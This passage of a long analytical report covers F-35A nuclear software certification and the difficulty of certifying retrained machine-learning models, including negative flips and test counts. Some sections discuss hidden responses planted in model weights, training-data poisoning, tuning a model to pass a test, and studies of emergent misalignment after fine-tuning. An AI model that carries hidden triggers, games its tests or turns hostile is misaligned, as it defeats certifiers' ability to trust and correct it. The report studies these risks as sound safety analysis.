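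Certification work continued after October 2023. HigherGov's *F-35 Squadrons*, a summary on a website that compiles government budget data, lists the nuclear work in the fiscal year 2026 request, including software regression testing, flight tests of the mission systems, tests of the aircraft's monitor and control system, and updates to nuclear safety documents. These plans are consistent with the Air Force preparing another version for approval, but a budget request shows only what the service planned to do.

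The totals for the wider budget line don't show how much recertification costs, because the line also pays for other F-35 work, including simulators, data recorders and tests of conventional weapons. In 2019 the Air Force forecast that the line would shrink to $15.6 million by fiscal year 2024. It spent $89 million that year, according to HigherGov, and asked for $48.4 million for 2026. An earlier edition of HigherGov's *F-35 Squadrons* has forecasts of around $50 million a year until 2029.

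### Is TR-3 certified for the nuclear mission?

The Air Force had almost certainly not certified TR-3 by September 2025, when the US services still had no combat-capable TR-3 aircraft. TR-3's certification status since then is not public.

The certification of October 2023 must have applied to aircraft with the older TR-2 computers, because deliveries with TR-3 began nine months later. Exchange Monitor had reported a month before the certification that the F-35A needed TR-3 to carry the B61-12, but the F-35 Joint Program Office told the publication that the TR-3 delays would not affect operational certification. According to congressional testimony from the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024), Air Combat Command completed its first Nuclear Weapon System Evaluation of the F-35A in the spring of 2024. That was also before the TR-3 deliveries, so the aircraft evaluated presumably had TR-2 as well.

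The Air Force treated TR-3 as a separate certification. In its fiscal year 2024 budget request, quoted by Exchange Monitor, it planned to "continue initial TR-3 nuclear certification hardware and software development and testing". Neither the office of the Secretary of the Air Force nor the program office would discuss the schedule.

In its 2022 request, the Air Force expected to finish the certification tasks in fiscal year 2024 but not to have the F-35A certified to carry the bomb until fiscal year 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *F35-A Nuke Cert Inches Rightward* (2021). In the same request, the Air Force stated that certification was needed by January 2024. The January 2024 date may have referred to the first certified aircraft and the 2026 date to later configurations such as TR-3. If so, the TR-3 delays have probably pushed the 2026 date back.

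TR-3 brings faster computers and, as the U.S. Air Force described it in 2019, new commercial operating systems, a new messaging architecture and modified middleware, which is software that carries data between other programs. If the F-35A's Critical Signals pass through these parts, engineers will have to show again that nothing can corrupt, forge or block the signals.

The software's functions have changed too. According to DOT&E, the first TR-3 release was meant to have the capabilities of 30R07, and the second was meant to add those of 30R08. A certified TR-3 version would therefore differ from the version checked in 2021 in both its computers and its functions.

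The software was also changing too quickly for certification to make much sense. Rosenberg reports in *Lockheed Martin F-35s delivered with 'robust' TR-3 training software* that Lockheed Martin moved to an improved training version soon after deliveries restarted in July 2024. A team that had started to check the July version would have been working on software that new aircraft no longer received.

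### What "all F-35As" would require

Air Combat Command told Breaking Defense that it expects all Air Force F-35As to reach a nuclear-certified configuration, "independent of their assigned lot number". The forecast does not mean that every F-35A now flies certified software.

Some aircraft would need hardware changes as well as new software. The 2019 budget request included wiring changes for a nuclear consent switch and an additional mission select switch. Lot 14 aircraft had extra nuclear hardware, so older ones may need modifications to match them.

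The Air Force would also need certified software for both the TR-2 and TR-3 computers, unless it first converted every TR-2 aircraft to TR-3. While both remain in nuclear service, a fix to shared code could need two checks, one for each version. Converting the older aircraft would remove the need for a second check, but the whole nuclear fleet would then depend on the TR-3 certification.

The Air Force says the bomb is compatible with any F-35 certified as dual-capable. This is true by definition, so it does not establish which aircraft are certified.

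### The allied fleets

The Netherlands was the first ally to publicly claim certification. In November 2023 the head of the Dutch Air Combat Command, Johan van Deventer, wrote that the air force had received "initial certification for the deterrence mission with the F-35", as The War Zone reported. This was weeks after the US certification, so the Dutch had probably prepared alongside the Americans. They expected their F-35As to be ready in early 2024 for every mission assigned to their F-16s, including the nuclear one. Deliveries with TR-3 had not begun, so the Dutch aircraft must have had TR-2 then.

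Italy also has F-35As from before TR-3 and plans for the F-35A to take over the nuclear role from its Tornados. Both countries could in principle assign the nuclear mission to their older F-35As while they wait for a TR-3 certification.

Belgium and Germany probably do not have that option. Lockheed Martin presented Belgium's first F-35A in December 2023, according to Breaking Defense, during the halt to TR-3 deliveries, so Belgium's aircraft very likely all have TR-3. Germany, which bought the F-35 largely for the nuclear role, should also receive only aircraft with TR-3 or newer. Neither country could then use a version certified for TR-2 computers. Late deliveries add to the wait. GAO found that all 110 aircraft Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

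Britain will join much later, as its first F-35As should arrive in the early 2030s (Jennings, 2026, *RAF prepares for return to nuclear role*). The planned F-35As will replace an equal number of F-35Bs (Aviation Week, *UK Confirms F-35A Order Plans To Boost Nuclear Mission*). In July 2026 officials were still studying how many aircraft and what refuelling support the mission would need (Aviation Week, *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission*). By the time crews start training, the certified software may be several releases newer than anything available today.

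Political debate in Britain has focused on who controls the bombs. Bowen supports the purchase in *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'*, but argues that Britain also needs a second nuclear system of its own because Washington will control the B61-12s. Britain will also depend on the United States for certified software, which will affect training and maintenance in peacetime as well as operations in a war.

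The program office will not discuss the current status of the other allies. The "-US" at the end of Block 30P06.041-US may mean that allies have their own editions of the software. If so, certifiers could not rely on a bit-for-bit match with the American file and would need evidence for each edition.

### The F-15E and the B-2

The same software version number, 8.0.1N, appears in the F-15E's certification documents at every stage. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, it was already in the title of the certification plan, dated July 2018. It is also in the design approval of April 2022 and the operational certification letter of August 2022, which went to all units of the US Air Force's European command. The Air Force had therefore chosen the version number at least four years before crews could use the software with the B61-12, although developers may have changed the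 software's contents in the meantime.

The operational letter links the units' readiness to a particular software version. F-15E crews who loaded a later version for the nuclear mission would be outside the terms of both the design approval and that letter.

The B-2's plan of December 2019 has no software version in its title, but the approval letter of July 2022 names P6.2.1. The B-2 programme may have left the choice of version open for longer. The F-35A's plan has no version in its title either.

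The meaning of the "N" in 8.0.1N is not public. It could stand for "nuclear", which would suggest that the F-15E has a separate nuclear edition, but conventional squadrons may have flown the same version. The Inspector General's evaluation covers how the Air Force approved 8.0.1N and P6.2.1, but not which versions the two fleets used afterwards. The evaluators expected all three aircraft to need further certifications and warned that unclear rules could delay those certifications.

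The Air Force is trying to change how it certifies all its nuclear aircraft. HigherGov's *Nuclear Weapons Support* describes a budget line that pays for a move to "risk-informed, digitally optimized approaches". This could reduce the work needed for low-risk updates, but the summary gives no example of a certification that became faster.

### Four possible arrangements

The Air Force could handle the difference between certified and current software in at least four ways:

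| Arrangement | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| **One release for all:** every F-35A flies the same certified version | The Air Force expects all its F-35As to reach a nuclear-certified configuration | 30R07 came out 17 months before certification was complete, and TR-2 and TR-3 need different software |
| **A separate nuclear release:** Lockheed Martin makes a nuclear edition alongside the ordinary one | The checked version has a "P" where ordinary releases have an "R"; the 2019 budget request lists nuclear software as a task of its own | Nobody has publicly explained the "P", and the nuclear software could be part of an ordinary release |
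| **An older version on designated aircraft:** nuclear units keep the certified version while others update | Only designated units hold the full certification, and the rules allow conventional-only releases | No official has publicly described a unit doing this |
| **Certification of only some releases:** the Air Force picks certain versions and skips the rest | The 2019 request planned delta certification for Lot 14 and TR-3, not for every release | It shows what the Air Force intended, not what it completed |

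The evidence best supports the last arrangement. The F-15E plan fits it too, since the Air Force chose a numbered version years in advance. A single release for the whole fleet is the arrangement least likely to have been in use in 2023, although it could become practical if every aircraft moves to TR-3 and certification gets much faster.

The arrangements can also be combined. If the Air Force certifies only some releases, a nuclear unit could stay on the certified version until the next one is certified, which would leave its pilots without newer conventional functions and security corrections. Or it could run newer releases and reload the certified version before nuclear duty, which would keep it more useful for conventional missions but take maintainers' time, possibly during a crisis. The public evidence does not show which, if either, F-35A units do.

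Older aircraft can also cover a gap. Before the F-35A had a nuclear role, Major General William Chambers told Congress that some F-15Es and F-16s in Europe would keep the mission until the F-35A was ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-15E can still cover a gap for the United States. Allied F-16s and Tornados are weaker substitutes because they can carry the B61-12 but cannot use its precision guidance. An ally that retires them will have only the F-35A to rely on.

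## What if the updated component is a machine-learning model?

No public source shows a machine-learning model in the F-35A's nuclear-critical software. Most of the aircraft's software design is secret, so this lack of evidence does not prove much, but a learned model there is unlikely because it would fit badly with the Air Force's rules. Lockheed Martin has flown a learned model in another part of the F-35's software, then retrained it on the ground and prepared it for the next flight.

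### What Lockheed Martin has tested

F-35 sensors pick up radio signals from radars and other emitters, and the aircraft compares them with a stored library of known signals. A radar that changes its operating mode may no longer match. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a case from patrols near NATO's eastern border after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Pilots knew from intelligence reports that a Russian-made SA-20 air defence system was present, but the jet did not identify it, possibly because the radar was using an unfamiliar wartime mode. Personnel then updated the data and reloaded it.

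On 23 February 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a flight test of a model meant to help with this problem, under the name Project Overwatch. The test and the work that followed went like this:

1. During a flight at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, the model resolved ambiguous signals and put its own identification on the pilot's display.
2. Engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters.
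3. They retrained the model "within minutes" to recognize the new type.
4. They reloaded it for the next flight, within the same mission planning cycle.

The model ran on the F-35's own computers, according to Breaking Defense's *Lockheed test-flies F-35 with artificial intelligence to quickly ID unknown contacts* (2026). A company spokesperson told Trevithick that the pilot saw both the existing system's identification and the model's.

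Lockheed Martin did not publish the flight date, the F-35 variant, the model's accuracy, how often it was wrong, or how the retrained model performed in the air. The company funded the Overwatch demonstration itself, without an Air Force contract, and describes integrating Overwatch into the aircraft only as a possibility.

The speed is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the "minutes" cover only the reprogramming. Trevithick points out that nobody has disclosed how long it took to get the data off the aircraft and the new model back on. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force wing that updates mission data files can already do so in hours for a growing number of systems, though older aircraft may take months.

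Retraining a machine-learning model to recognize a new radar may also change how it identifies radars it already recognized, whereas an analyst can add the new radar to a signal library without changing the other entries.

Lockheed Martin's *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* says the company has also demonstrated AI that controls a drone in flight, using hardware and software designs built for future F-35 flight tests. TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated* describes a touchscreen tablet that a pilot could use to direct several drones. This is evidence that F-35 pilots may one day command AI-controlled aircraft, but not that the F-35 itself would carry the learned model.

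### New weights make a new version

A model's weights affect what the weapon system does, so they count as software under the definition in the Department of the Air Force manual. Retraining therefore produces a new version even if the code stays the same, and a bit-for-bit comparison with the certified version would fail.

With ordinary software, engineers can find the lines of code that changed after a failed comparison. The manual relies on this, because the changed sections should determine how much regression testing the update needs. Retraining a model usually shifts many weights slightly, and engineers can rarely match a single weight to a function such as recognizing one radar. They would know that the file had changed but not which behaviour to retest, so they would have to test all of the model's behaviour. Developers can limit retraining to a small part of the model, but the effects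 may still spread to other behaviour.

The independent verification team should also rebuild the software and compare the result with the developer's version. For a model, the team could accept the developer's weights and rebuild only the code that runs them, but this would not protect against someone planting misleading examples in the training data. Alternatively, the team could repeat the training. This produces an identical file only if the developer recorded every random choice and the computers do the arithmetic in the same order, since rounding can otherwise change the weights slightly.

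Repeating the training would require both the code and the training data. Under the manual, the program office must already give the team all the data it needs to judge compliance, which on a plain reading would include the training data.

### Can anyone review the weights?

Under the Department of the Air Force manual, all source code, including computer-generated code, should be "intelligible and easily audited" by the verification team. A program office could argue that a model's weights are not source code. The program that runs the model is often short and could be written in C, one of the languages the manual recommends. A reviewer could read all of it and find that it multiplies inputs by weights and adds the results. This might satisfy the manual's wording, but the reviewer would learn almost nothing about which radars the model recognizes.

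The weights are arguably closer to computer-generated code, because an automatic process produces them and they determine what the software does. That reading fits the purpose of the rule better, and under it the weights fail the test, since nobody can audit millions of numbers by reading them. The rule uses "should" rather than "shall", so a program office could propose another method, but the manual does not offer one for learned models.

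Some of the standard tests would also lose much of their value. The manual's preferred test for finding unused code records which statements run. In a simple neural network, almost every statement runs for every input, so the test could show full coverage after a single radar signal.

Searching for sabotage during a cross-check analysis would be even harder. A hidden function in ordinary code needs instructions that a reviewer might find, but a model's hidden response to one rare signal could be spread across thousands of weights. Testers would discover it only if they happened to try that signal or something close to it.

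A learned model would have less trouble with the rules on timing and memory. Software that cancels Critical Signals must not use random execution or allocate more memory while it runs. A small model with fixed weights can give the same output for the same input, do the same number of calculations each time and use a fixed area of memory. Its timing may be easier to predict than that of a conventional program with many branches.

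### Could a model keep learning in flight?

Engineers retrained the Overwatch model on the ground. Trevithick describes a more ambitious goal for electronic warfare, a system that analyses an unfamiliar signal and updates itself during the same mission.

The Department of the Air Force manual forbids software that can modify its own instructions or those of another application. There are two ways to apply this to a model that learns in flight:

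- **Weights are data.** The processor's instructions stay the same while the numbers change. The manual lets software write to variables as it runs, and navigation software constantly revises its estimate of the aircraft's position without anyone calling this self-modification.
- **Weights act as instructions.** A position estimate is something the program works on, but weights determine how the program responds to a given input. Changing them can have the same effect as rewriting the code.

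The first reading is closer to the words of the rule and the second to its purpose. Even under the first, in-flight learning would not be acceptable for the nuclear mission, because units may use only the certified configuration, and once the model updated itself the aircraft would be running weights that nobody had checked.

If the Safety Center certified the starting weights together with the learning method, as a program office might suggest, the verification team would have to show that every set of weights the method could produce was safe. An enemy could also influence those weights by transmitting misleading signals, since the model would train on them. The same approach is reasonable for a navigation program if engineers can set limits on each value it estimates.

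The protections against tampering would also be a poor fit for a model that learns in flight. Software must stop all Critical Signals if it detects an unauthorized change to its executable code, but that wording doesn't cover weights in writable memory. The aircraft must also verify its files each time it starts. Weights saved from the previous flight would no longer match the approved file, so the aircraft would presumably reject them or revert to the certified ones, losing what the model had learned.

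Engineers on the ground could instead send new weights to an aircraft in flight, which would avoid the ban on self-modification. The Air Force is working on ways to update software mid-mission, according to Trevithick, and the manual allows over-the-air transmission of critical software if encryption or a similar method protects it. The Safety Center would still have to certify the new weights before an aircraft could use them for the nuclear mission.

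### One model in three positions

A hypothetical model identifies emitters from their signals, as the Overwatch model does, and engineers retrain it every month. How much checking each new version needs depends mainly on where its output goes.

#### On the pilot's display

Suppose the model runs in its own partition and sends its identifications only to the pilot's display, and none of its output reaches nuclear-critical software. If the aircraft qualifies for continuous delivery under Attachment 2 of the manual, the program office could load new weights every month, or after every flight, without a new nuclear certification. Automated regression tests would have to run each time, but nobody would need to understand the weights for nuclear safety purposes.

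Retraining a model in this position is a fairly easy update. If the model keeps the same size and structure, the new weights use the same memory and processing time and produce messages in the same format. The regression tests would still be relevant because they focus on connections and shared hardware. A larger replacement model would need more care because it could take processing time from other software.

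These checks do not show that the model's identifications are correct. A mistake could still lead a pilot into range of an enemy missile, so the model would also need ordinary combat testing.

Overwatch might not qualify as nuclear-critical software. But Lockheed Martin integrated the model into the F-35's information fusion system, so retraining it could affect any nuclear-critical software that uses fused data.

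Without approval under Attachment 2, the program office would have to submit an impact statement for new weights and wait for the reviewers, who have no deadline. Reloading a model before the next flight would then be realistic only for conventional missions.

#### In mission planning on the ground

Now suppose the same model helps planners choose a target. It identifies a signal as coming from a particular enemy headquarters, and a planning tool proposes the coordinates. The tool is exempt from nuclear safety certification because it is mission-planning software, and human intent comes later, when a person enters the target.

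The exemption still formally applies, because under the Department of the Air Force manual it does not depend on who or what suggested the target. The model could receive new weights every month without a nuclear safety check, provided the aircraft's own software stayed the same.

Whether the reason for the exemption still holds depends on what the person can check:

| What the model does | What people do | Is the choice of target really theirs? |
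|---|---|---|
| Plans a route to a target that commanders have chosen | Enter the target | Yes |
| Proposes a target and shows its evidence | Compare it with a separate source, then enter it | Mostly |
| Proposes a target without evidence | Enter it because the model is usually right | Only formally |
| Writes the target file | Load the file | Only formally, and they may miss a wrong digit |

If a model proposes the wrong target, a crew entering the coordinates by hand can still copy them without error. The aircraft then protects those coordinates as a Critical Signal, even though the target is wrong. To catch the mistake, someone needs evidence that did not come from the model, such as a satellite image, and enough time and authority to reject the target.

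There is a good argument for keeping the exemption anyway. Human analysts have always proposed targets, and nobody expects the pilot to repeat their work. Nuclear certification is mainly meant to prevent accidental or unauthorized use, and a bad proposal cannot release a bomb because political leaders must still authorize the strike and the pilot must still carry it out.

But planners can question an analyst about a doubtful target, whereas they may not be able to find out why a model proposed it. A retrained model could also change its proposals for every planner at once, and the nuclear certifiers would have no reason to know about it. The exemption is therefore still sound with regard to accidental release, but it gives little protection against a mistaken target. Requiring planners to confirm each proposed target from a separate source would help, and developers could still retrain the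 model as often as they liked.

#### In the navigation path

Finally, suppose engineers build the model into the software that merges the aircraft's navigation sources. When the model identifies a jammer, the software ignores the affected source. Because the model now influences navigation validation, it would most likely need a cross-check analysis, as would every retrained version.

The Safety Center approved the F-35A's software about 13 months after the verification team's final report. Suppose each version of the model takes that long to approve, and the team checks one version at a time, always picking the newest available.

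The team receives version 0 in month 0. When the Safety Center approves it in month 13, developers have just finished version 13. Nuclear units load version 0, and the team starts on version 13, which the Safety Center approves in month 26. In month 25, the units are still using version 0, which is 25 versions behind the latest. On average, the units are 19 versions behind.

For a check that takes *L* months, the average gap is (3*L* − 1)/2 versions:

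| Length of each check | Gap just after approval | Gap in the month before the next approval | Average gap | Versions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 13 versions | 25 versions | 19 versions | 1 in 13 |
| 6 months | 6 versions | 11 versions | 8.5 versions | 1 in 6 |
| 3 months | 3 versions | 5 versions | 4 versions | 1 in 3 |
| 1 month | 1 version | 1 version | 1 version | All |

With more staff, a new team could start work every month. Thirteen checks would then be under way at once, and every version would eventually reach nuclear units, but each would be 13 versions behind the latest one when it arrived. If engineers retrained the model every day, which would be closer to the pace of Overwatch, the gap would be almost 400 versions.

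The 13-month figure comes from a single case that included a dispute over the verification team's independence, and it leaves out the team's work before its report. Checking one small model could be much faster. The number of versions also exaggerates the problem if each round of retraining changes little. But engineers would choose monthly retraining mainly because jammers change quickly, and in that case an old version could be a real handicap.

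Engineers could avoid the growing gap by never retraining the model, but even a fixed model would be hard to certify in this position because the team would have to review weights that nobody can interpret.

A model that could only stop a weapon release might face an easier check, because the Department of the Air Force manual waives safety analysis and evaluation for navigation information that can only block a Critical Signal and plays no part in navigation validation. Because the model would send information to nuclear-critical software, retraining it would probably still require regression testing, and the program office could not use continuous delivery. A mistaken block would leave the weapon safe but could stop a mission that the President had ordered.

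### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026) directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to work with vendors so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. The F-35A waited 13 months for safety approval, about 13 times as long. Deployment within 30 days is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models in future.

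The target does not directly cover a model like Overwatch's. The memorandum sets it for "frontier AI models", the most advanced general-purpose systems, which companies release to the public. A model that Lockheed Martin trains to recognize military radars is not released publicly, so the 30 days would never begin. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, also describes the target as a matter of delivery and integration with AI vendors. The memorandum does not order the Air Force to put every new model into its aircraft.

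Commercial models could come close to the nuclear mission more easily on the ground than in the aircraft. One of the memorandum's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for military decisions, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. If nuclear planners used such agents, they could be using a new model to propose targets within weeks of its release, and the software manual's exemption for mission planning would still apply. This is an inference, since the memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons and its classified annex may treat them separately.

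Other parts of the memorandum apply to more than commercial models. The Department of War lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow AI, and it created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The nuclear surety standards come from Department of Defense policy and the software rules from an Air Force manual, so on a literal reading the board might be able to waive them. No public document shows that the board has done so, or that the department intended it to have this power over nuclear weapons.

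The two policies also differ on risk. The memorandum directs officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", presumably meaning models that do not behave quite as intended. For nuclear-critical software, the Air Force accepts delay to reduce the chance of unintended behaviour. Both priorities can be reasonable in their own areas, since a faulty office assistant does far less damage than a faulty release command, but the memorandum's public text does not specify where the faster approach stops applying.

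In its AI strategy, cleared for publication in April, the Department of the Air Force (2026) asks testers for enough evidence to support "a rapid fielding decision" and promises to challenge old requirements that do not add direct value for its forces. It says it will still meet legal duties such as privacy, information security and records management. Nuclear surety is not among its examples, but the list is not meant to be complete. The department also says AI testing should match the risk of the mission.

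A program manager could therefore use the strategy to challenge a 13-month wait, and the Safety Center could use it to defend one. An explicit exception for nuclear-critical software would prevent that dispute.

The policies are easier to reconcile on aircraft design. The Department of War wants AI systems built from modules that engineers can replace quickly, with enough documentation for other companies to connect to them without the prime contractor's help. Continuous delivery on a nuclear aircraft also depends on clear separation between components. If the F-35 programme followed both policies, it could frequently retrain a model used in the pilot's display, and the verification team would need less help from Lockheed Martin to understand how the model connects to the rest of the aircraft. However, the documentation requested in the memorandum covers only the interfaces, so the team would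 need a separate right to the weights and training data.

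## How much can retraining change a model, and can tests show it?

Retraining can change a model's answer to any input, including inputs unlike anything in the new training data. In two experiments with image classifiers, 3% to 6% of answers went from right to wrong in the new version, even though it was more accurate overall. Ordinary tests can measure losses of this size. But showing that a dangerous failure is rarer than one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and engineers must repeat them for every retrained version unless they can show that earlier evidence still applies.

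### Why the effects of retraining spread

Regression testing works if engineers can tell what a change could have affected. In ordinary software they often can, because different inputs send the program down different paths, and a new component affects only the paths that run through it. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* saves work by reusing the old reliability measurements for paths the update does not touch. Components can still interfere through shared memory or timing, but engineers can look for those connections.

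A neural network has no such separate paths, since nearly every input uses the same weights. Take an invented model with only two weights. It measures two features of a radar signal, A and B, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each by its weight, and reports a threat if the total is at least 0.5. The old weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The model misses a new radar, so engineers retrain it and the weights become 0.5 and 0.5:

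| | Feature A | Feature B | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New radar | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 (missed) | 0.55 (detected) |
| Familiar radar | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 (detected) | 0.45 (missed) |

The retrained model detects the new radar but no longer detects a familiar one. Training on both radars could have prevented this, but that approach can only help with radars in the training data. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that standard training lowers the average error without constraining the model's answer to any particular input.

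### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and its successor gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured negative flips on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It compared two copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers for 10.4% of the images, so replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2% of the images and correct as many errors. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one caused negative flips on 3%.

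Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, tested an update that adds new categories, as engineers might add new radar types to a classifier. The old network had learned half of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and a larger new network learned all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images flipped from right to wrong.

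Sheng and Lu found the same pattern in language models that companies had actually released. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave old and new versions the same questions, with settings that made each model's answers repeatable. The table puts the results on a common scale, as a share of the answers the old version got right:

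| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image network, trained again | ImageNet | None | About 6.6% |
| Larger image network, twice the categories | ImageNet, original categories | +3.2 points | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Hard multiple-choice questions | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

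The highest figures come from tests on which the old model did badly, so some of its right answers were probably luck. Qwen2.5 already got about nine in ten of the school problems right, and it got few of those wrong after retraining. A reliable sensor model should therefore lose a smaller share of its right answers than a poor one.

These updates also changed more than a monthly retraining would. Ricci and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks from scratch, which they describe as the hardest setting for avoiding flips. But lighter retraining can also cause flips. In another experiment, they retrained only the last layer of an image network while doubling its number of categories, and 7.08% of the images in the original categories flipped from right to wrong.

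Selective retesting might still work if engineers could predict which cases will flip. Sheng and Lu tried several predictors, including the models' confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs, but none was best for every task and update. On programming problems, the old model's low confidence sometimes predicted flips no better than chance. Selective retesting is therefore a poor way to check a model's own answers.

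### From 95% to 96%

Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on the same 10,000 test cases. The old version gets 9,500 right and the new one 9,600, so the new version must fix exactly 100 more cases than it breaks. It makes 400 errors in total, and anywhere from none to all of them could be negative flips:

| How the two versions' errors relate | Cases fixed | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|
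| The new version only fixes errors | 100 | 0 |
| Errors overlap about as much as in the image experiments | 227 | 127 |
| Errors are unrelated | 480 | 380 |
| No case defeats both versions | 500 | 400 |

If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the new version would fail on 4% of the 9,500 cases the old one got right, which is 380. In experiments by Yan and colleagues and by Ricci and colleagues, networks trained without special measures had roughly a third as many of these failures as unrelated errors would produce, which here would be about 127.

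The accuracy figure is the same in every row. The figure also counts every case equally, so a certifier would need to know whether the 127 broken cases involved obscure civilian radars or the air defence system a crew is most likely to meet.

### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, can change language models in stranger ways. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, it gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

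Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result on GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code to isolate the effect of the insecure examples, then had the models complete 240 neutral sentences. Only two of the 12 became consistently worse in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. In most affected cases, stopping the training early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

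In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight smaller models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible). The average change ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, with no clear link to size. The study shows that smaller models can change a great deal with other training data, but it cannot test the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein found, because none of its models had more than 70 billion weights.

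*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. This is not very reassuring for a certifier, because two similar training sets could have quite different side effects.

Hostile answers are unlikely to carry over to a small sensor model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links them to a persona already present in the language model before fine-tuning, and a network trained only on radar pulses has no human text from which to learn one. Training on one task can still change a sensor model's behaviour on another, and the image experiments are better evidence of how large that change might be.

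There is less direct evidence on small models that engineers retrain repeatedly. In *AdaptAV*, Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues (2026) retrained a vehicle's vision model with 3.2 million weights in four rounds, using a larger model's answers as training labels. Its average precision at detecting cars in a new set of driving videos rose from 0.6% to nearly 60%. Retraining was clearly worthwhile, but average precision cannot show which cars one version detected and the next missed.

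### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability *p* on each test. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
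|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

If one test fails, the last figure rises to about 4.7 million. If engineers retrain the model in response, they have a new version and must start counting again. A model retrained every month would need about 36 million tests a year.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The model stays the same** throughout the tests.
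- **The tests resemble real use.** In war this includes enemy behaviour that nobody has recorded.
- **The tests are independent and equally likely to fail.** A thousand pulses from one radar on one afternoon are closer to a single test than to a thousand.
- **Testers recognize every failure,** which means they know the right answer each time.
- **Developers have not tuned the model to the test.** *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that developers may adjust a system specifically to pass a test that allows no failures.

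Collecting three million independent, realistic test cases with known answers is much harder than running a model on them. The vision model that Zhu and colleagues retrained takes about 5 milliseconds per image, so it could process three million images in a little over four hours.

#### Carrying earlier evidence over

Nobody tests ordinary flight software three million times after each correction, and Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* how certifiers can justify confidence in it with far less testing. Careful development makes it likely that the software has no serious faults, and earlier operation without failures, such as in flight tests, reduces the remaining doubt. This argument works poorly for learned models. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that nobody can expect self-driving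 software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

Engineers could instead measure how much the new version differs from the old one. Every failure of the new version is either a case that the old version also failed or a negative flip, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + negative flip rate

Suppose earlier evidence puts the old version's failure rate below one in a million. If the two versions then agree on three million independent inputs, the flip rate is also below one in a million, so the new version's failure rate is below two in a million. If each of the first two bounds has 95% confidence, the combined bound has at least 90%. Engineers don't need to know the right answers for this test, because two versions that agree cannot have produced a flip, so they could use unlabelled recordings from ordinary flights.

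Having people examine each disagreement between versions works only for very small changes. If the versions disagreed as often as the two ImageNet networks did, three million comparisons would produce about 312,000 disagreements.

### Can developers limit the change?

#### Training methods

The simplest way to avoid flips is to keep the old model, but that gives up any improvement. Yan and colleagues' compromise, focal distillation, penalizes the new model during training for departing from the old one's output, with an extra penalty on examples the old one got right. In their ImageNet experiment, it cut flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of cases, with almost no change in overall error. Averaging the outputs of many networks cut flips to 1.70%, but the combined model had about 16 times as many weights, which would be a serious burden on an aircraft's computers.

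Ricci and colleagues combined distillation with a method that keeps the old categories well separated from the new ones. With the larger network, flips fell from 6.14% to 3.49%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. Other developers blend the old and new weights, as *RAGFlip* (2026) describes, or keep both models and choose between their answers.

Sheng and Lu tested a version of that last approach, sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one of three examples, this repaired 29% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, it repaired a similar or larger share but did not improve accuracy, because the old model gave wrong answers to some questions that the new one would have answered correctly.

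These methods are useful where an occasional mistake is tolerable, such as an extra identification on a pilot's display. But a flip rate of 2.35% still means 23,500 flips per million cases, which is far too many for a nuclear function.

#### Fixed test suites

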